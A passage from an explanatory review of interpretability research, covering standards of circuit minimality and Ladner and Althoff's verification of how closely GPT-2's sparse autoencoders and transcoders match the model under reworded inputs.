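Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards. A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one part whose removal would break it, and locally minimal if removing any single part would break it. It is subset-minimal if removing any part or group of parts would break it, and cardinally minimal if no smaller circuit would work. The three-term circuit above is locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

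They prove that the simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. This condition holds when the solver checks a range of inputs together with a range of values for the deleted parts, provided that any mixture of those values is also allowed. To find the smallest circuit, they look for small groups of parts where every valid circuit must contain at least one part from each group, then choose the smallest set of parts that includes at least one from each. Even a partial list of groups gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs on MNIST, the simple search found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no valid circuit was smaller.

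Even with a guarantee, someone has to work out what each part of the circuit does. The full network may also produce the same behaviour without the circuit, as with the one Somani constructed in GPT-2.

### Proving that a sparse autoencoder matches its model

Researchers who interpret language models more often study features from a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the model's activations, or from a transcoder, a similar network that imitates the output of an MLP layer. Ladner and Althoff tested how well these substitutes match the model when the input changes slightly.

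They first reworded sentences without changing the meaning and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They searched for the rewordings that changed these features most in substitutes for five language models. In the worst layer, the smallest changes left an overlap equivalent to about 8 of the 20 features for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder and 16 for its transcoder. After the largest changes, these fell to about 2 and 11. The true worst-case overlaps could be lower, because the search may have missed some rewordings.

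Stable features alone don't show that a substitute is accurate. A substitute that always reported the same 20 features would have perfect overlap but reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the error. They took the activations that reworded versions of a sentence produce at one layer and enclosed them in a continuous region. The verifier proved an upper bound on the difference between the substitute's output and the model's, for every coordinate and every point in that region. A search for bad examples gave a lower bound on the worst error, so the true value lies between the two.

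For GPT-2, the errors were substantial at every layer and grew towards the output. The lower limit grew as well, so loose bounds can't be the only cause.

The researchers then retrained the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with a penalty on the size of the proved error region, leaving GPT-2 unchanged. The proved limit on the error fell by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell by 81% to 13.9, which implies it was about 73 before.

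#### Are fewer features easier to interpret?

Ladner and Althoff conclude that the retrained autoencoder is more interpretable because it is sparser. A reader has fewer features to go through, but this helps only if each feature still has a clear meaning and the list includes what matters. Sparse autoencoders usually trade accuracy against sparsity, so an improvement in both is impressive, but it raises the question of what the retraining changed.

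The training may have switched off features simply because an inactive feature adds nothing to the proved error region. Interval-based training of classifiers switches neurons off for a similar reason, regardless of what those neurons represent. The remaining features may also now respond to different text, in which case their old labels would be wrong. Researchers could check this by labelling the features again and testing whether the new labels predict when each feature is active on new text. Ladner and Althoff warn that even an accurate substitute may lack a feature for something unsafe, so an auditor would never see it.

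The retraining did little to stabilise the explanation. Of the 20 most active features for the original sentence, the verifier could prove for only two or three that they stay among the most active throughout the region. The researchers attribute this to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings. If the model's computation changes, the features of an accurate substitute should change too.

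This explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete, since the prediction stayed the same for the other 79%. The region also contains activations that no sentence produces, and the verifier has to allow for those. Two or three is a proved minimum, so more features may survive in practice. To separate these causes, researchers could repeat the experiment on a language model trained to give stable answers to reworded text.

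#### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these proofs covers one layer and assumes that the activations lie inside the chosen region. To cover a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose checking each block of layers separately and then proving that every output of one block falls inside the region already checked for the next. The regions are still too small for this. The one at GPT-2's sixth layer is about a fifth of the size needed.

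A verifier could narrow the gap by taking longer to compute tighter bounds, or by checking larger regions, though larger regions make the next block harder to verify. The researchers think it is more realistic for developers to retrain some blocks of the language model to be more robust. Retraining might make the model less capable, a risk that did not arise in the experiments on GPT-2's autoencoder because they left the network unchanged.
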